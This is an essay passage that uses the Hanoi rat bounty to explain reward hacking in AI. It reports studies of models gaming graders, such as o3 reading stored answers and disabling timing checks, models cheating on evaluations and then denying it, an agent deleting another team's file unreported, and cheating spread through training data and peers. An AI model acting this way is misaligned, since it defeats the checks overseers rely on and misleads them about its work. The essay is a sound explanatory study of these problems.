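Vann wanted more readers than an academic monograph usually gets. Gilbert reports that Vann thought of making a graphic history in his office, when he noticed his collection of colonial cartoons beside *Abina and the Important Men*, a graphic history by Trevor Getz. The book he and Clarke published in 2018 has about a hundred pages of comics and as many of essays and documents. Speech bubbles have red borders for Vietnamese and blue for French, because Vann wanted to show that the two groups lived side by side but barely understood each other.

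Vann reads the rat hunt as a story about power. The French had designed Hanoi to look orderly and permanent, but pirates on the Red River still threatened the city, and officials took about three months to discover the trade in rats. Vann told Gilbert that this trade showed how little the French controlled even their own capital, and he described it as Vietnamese resistance to colonialism. He told Saigoneer, "They really hack the colonial state in 1902."

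Economists read the story as an example of a badly designed reward. On this reading, it hardly matters that the officials were French and the residents Vietnamese, because American hunters at Fort Benning reportedly looked for spare pig tails to exchange for a bounty.

The two readings are compatible. The economists explain why a rat farm made money, and Vann explains why people might have felt free to run one: they owed the French nothing, and the villages outside the city limits were already used to smuggling. Few Vietnamese records survive, so it is hard to tell whether a rat farmer meant to defy the administration or only to earn money.

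Vann also draws a lesson about modernisation, warning against "absolute faith in globalization and modernity." The rats in the new sewers were the first unintended consequence of the rebuilding, and the rat farms were the second.

AI writers have taken up the economists' reading, though few of them seem to mention Hanoi by name. The 2018 paper on robustness in AGI alignment uses the Hanoi story to illustrate Goodhart's law. Synthesis AI's company blog mentions it in a complaint that people still repeat the cobra story when other stories "certainly happened and have been well documented." That description fits the campaign itself, but the evidence for the fraud is thinner.

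### Tails, rewards and dumped dirt

The AI equivalent of selling tails is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." It is common in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. Many researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward.

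The closest AI parallel to rat farming is a thought experiment. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. The robot can get the best score by picking up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and picking it up again.

| Part | Hanoi | Vacuum cleaner |
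|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | Colonial officials | The designer |
| What they want | Fewer rats | A clean floor |
| Proxy | Rat tails | Dirt picked up |
| Reward | One cent per tail | Points for dirt |
| Who responds | Residents | The robot |
| How they game it | Breeding rats | Dumping dirt |

Russell and Norvig recommend rewarding the robot for a clean floor. The equivalent in Hanoi would have been paying for a measured fall in the number of living rats. Rewarding the result is easier for a robot's designer than it would have been for the city, because one robot is responsible for the whole floor.

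The robot vacuum differs from a rat farmer in two ways. It can collect the same dirt over and over, while a farmer has to keep producing new rats. Dumping the dirt also leaves the floor no dirtier than it started, so the robot has a perverse incentive but does not produce a cobra effect.

Most of the specification gaming that researchers have recorded is less harmful still. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post about a list of examples kept by DeepMind researchers, mentions simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to move fast but instead grew very tall and gained speed by falling over. In another example, a program learned to play invalid moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The designers got nothing useful, but they lost only their effort. Clip and release had much the same result in Hanoi, where the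 city paid a cent for the tail of a rat that was still alive.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, as it was for the falling creatures. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the system finds a bug or a missing rule in its environment, as the board-game program did. The first usually requires a different reward, and the second a better-guarded environment.

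Hanoi had both problems. Paying for tails was a flaw in the reward, while the smugglers who brought rats from the provinces exploited a missing rule, or at least an unenforced one. Guards on the roads into Hanoi might have caught some of the smugglers, but they would not have stopped anyone from clipping tails in the sewers.

### Did the cheats know what was wanted?

The people selling tails in Hanoi presumably understood that the French wanted dead rats, but they put their own interests first. Early game-playing systems had no such understanding. For example, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent could not have known that it was cheating because, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the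 game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

Language models can describe what their users want, which makes them more like Hanoi's rat catchers. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, found OpenAI's model o3 cheating on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring software compared the result with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program searched for the stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

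METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions matched the user's wishes. An answer given afterwards is also weak evidence of what guided the model at the time.

The reasoning that models write while they work is better evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) quotes o3 working on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. o3 noticed that the software did not enforce this rule and wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves."

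o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks, HCAST, and in every run of one task from another set, RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks showed the model the entire scoring function, which may have prompted o3 to bypass it and made doing so easier. Those tasks may also have been harder. METR thinks it missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

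Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. In most runs, o3 still planned to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as research with real consequences for scientists, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. The human testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Still, paying for a proxy does not lead everyone to game it. METR's testers had agreed to work for an organisation they presumably had nothing against, unlike most people in colonial Hanoi. Vann's reading is useful here because the relationship between those who offer a reward and those who earn it may matter as much as the terms.

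Later models cheated as well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. METR had found o3 very open about its methods, whereas a model that cheats and then denies it is more like someone handing a clerk the tail of a living rat.

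Instructions seem to work better than they did with o3, though not completely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. With no warning, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. But a warning increased cheating in four models. The models also searched the web less for published solutions and probed the testing system more. Similarly, paying for whole carcasses in Hanoi would have stopped people from clipping rats' tails and releasing them, but not from farming rats.

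Current AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences among the best models may be due to chance, since the 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large for that. The models all faced the same loopholes, so the loopholes alone cannot explain why some cheated so much more.

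A low rate might partly reflect cheating that the test did not catch. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring. The officials in Hanoi did not detect the cheating until somebody noticed rats without tails.

Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating does not resemble the rat farms. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This eased the original problem but created a new one for the other team.

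The residents had interests of their own, but it is less clear whether the models do. On its alignment blog, OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The rat farmers clearly had the second kind of motive, since they wanted tails only for the money. But a model can also cheat out of habit, without thinking about the grader.

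### A habit that outlasts the reward

Rat farmers had no reason to keep cutting off tails once the administration stopped paying, but the models in METR's tests cheated even though they received no reward for their scores. METR attributes this to training, where the models learned to cheat because it earned a reward, and says they carried the behaviour over to tasks that looked similar. The bounty gave residents a reason to cheat, but training changes the system itself, which is the most important thing the Hanoi story leaves out.

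*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how little it can take to start such a habit. In its experiment, a model plays a game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, it could answer 2 × 3 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. It can edit both files, so it can solve the problem, change the target, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the test but checked the arithmetic separately, so they always knew when it had cheated.

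They first trained eight small open models on the game by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and, before the reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They kept only the 15,599 examples that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. The cheats also passed, so the selection could not remove them, just as a clerk counting tails could not tell which came from living rats.

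After imitating the examples, the models still hardly ever cheated, but reinforcement learning then made cheating routine. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 85 to 96 percent of its answers, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. It almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done in the examples. A smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number instead.

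Even after the bad examples, Llama 3.1-8B's rate of cheating stayed close to zero, and two smaller models cheated less than 20 percent of the time. In a further experiment with small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Cheating started sooner when that share was larger, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

Models that had learned to cheat in the number game also cheated on standard programming exercises, for instance by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into the code. The models were small and the exercises still involved programming, so the experiment does not show that a model that cheats on code will behave badly everywhere.

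Evidence on that wider question is mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and found no misaligned answers by their main measure. They found more activity in an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona, though less than in models trained on bad advice. Faisal reports that Anthropic published stronger results in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

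A model can also pick up cheating from other models without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see their teammates' work. When an agent saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it cheated 94 percent of the time. On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

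Rat farming may have spread from village to village in a similar way, though a villager who saw the clerks turn a neighbour away would have learned that the trick no longer paid. In Vaid's experiments, however, 34 percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as passing the test by any means, and they leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when asked. Similarly, if the administration in Hanoi had announced that it was buying tails from any source, breeding rats would not have been dishonest, although the city would have had just as many rats.

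Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which this method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found some limits in its own experiments. Prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly tend to protect against it better, but not reliably, so developers may find it hard to choose a prompt in advance. Longer training also weakened the protection in some cases.
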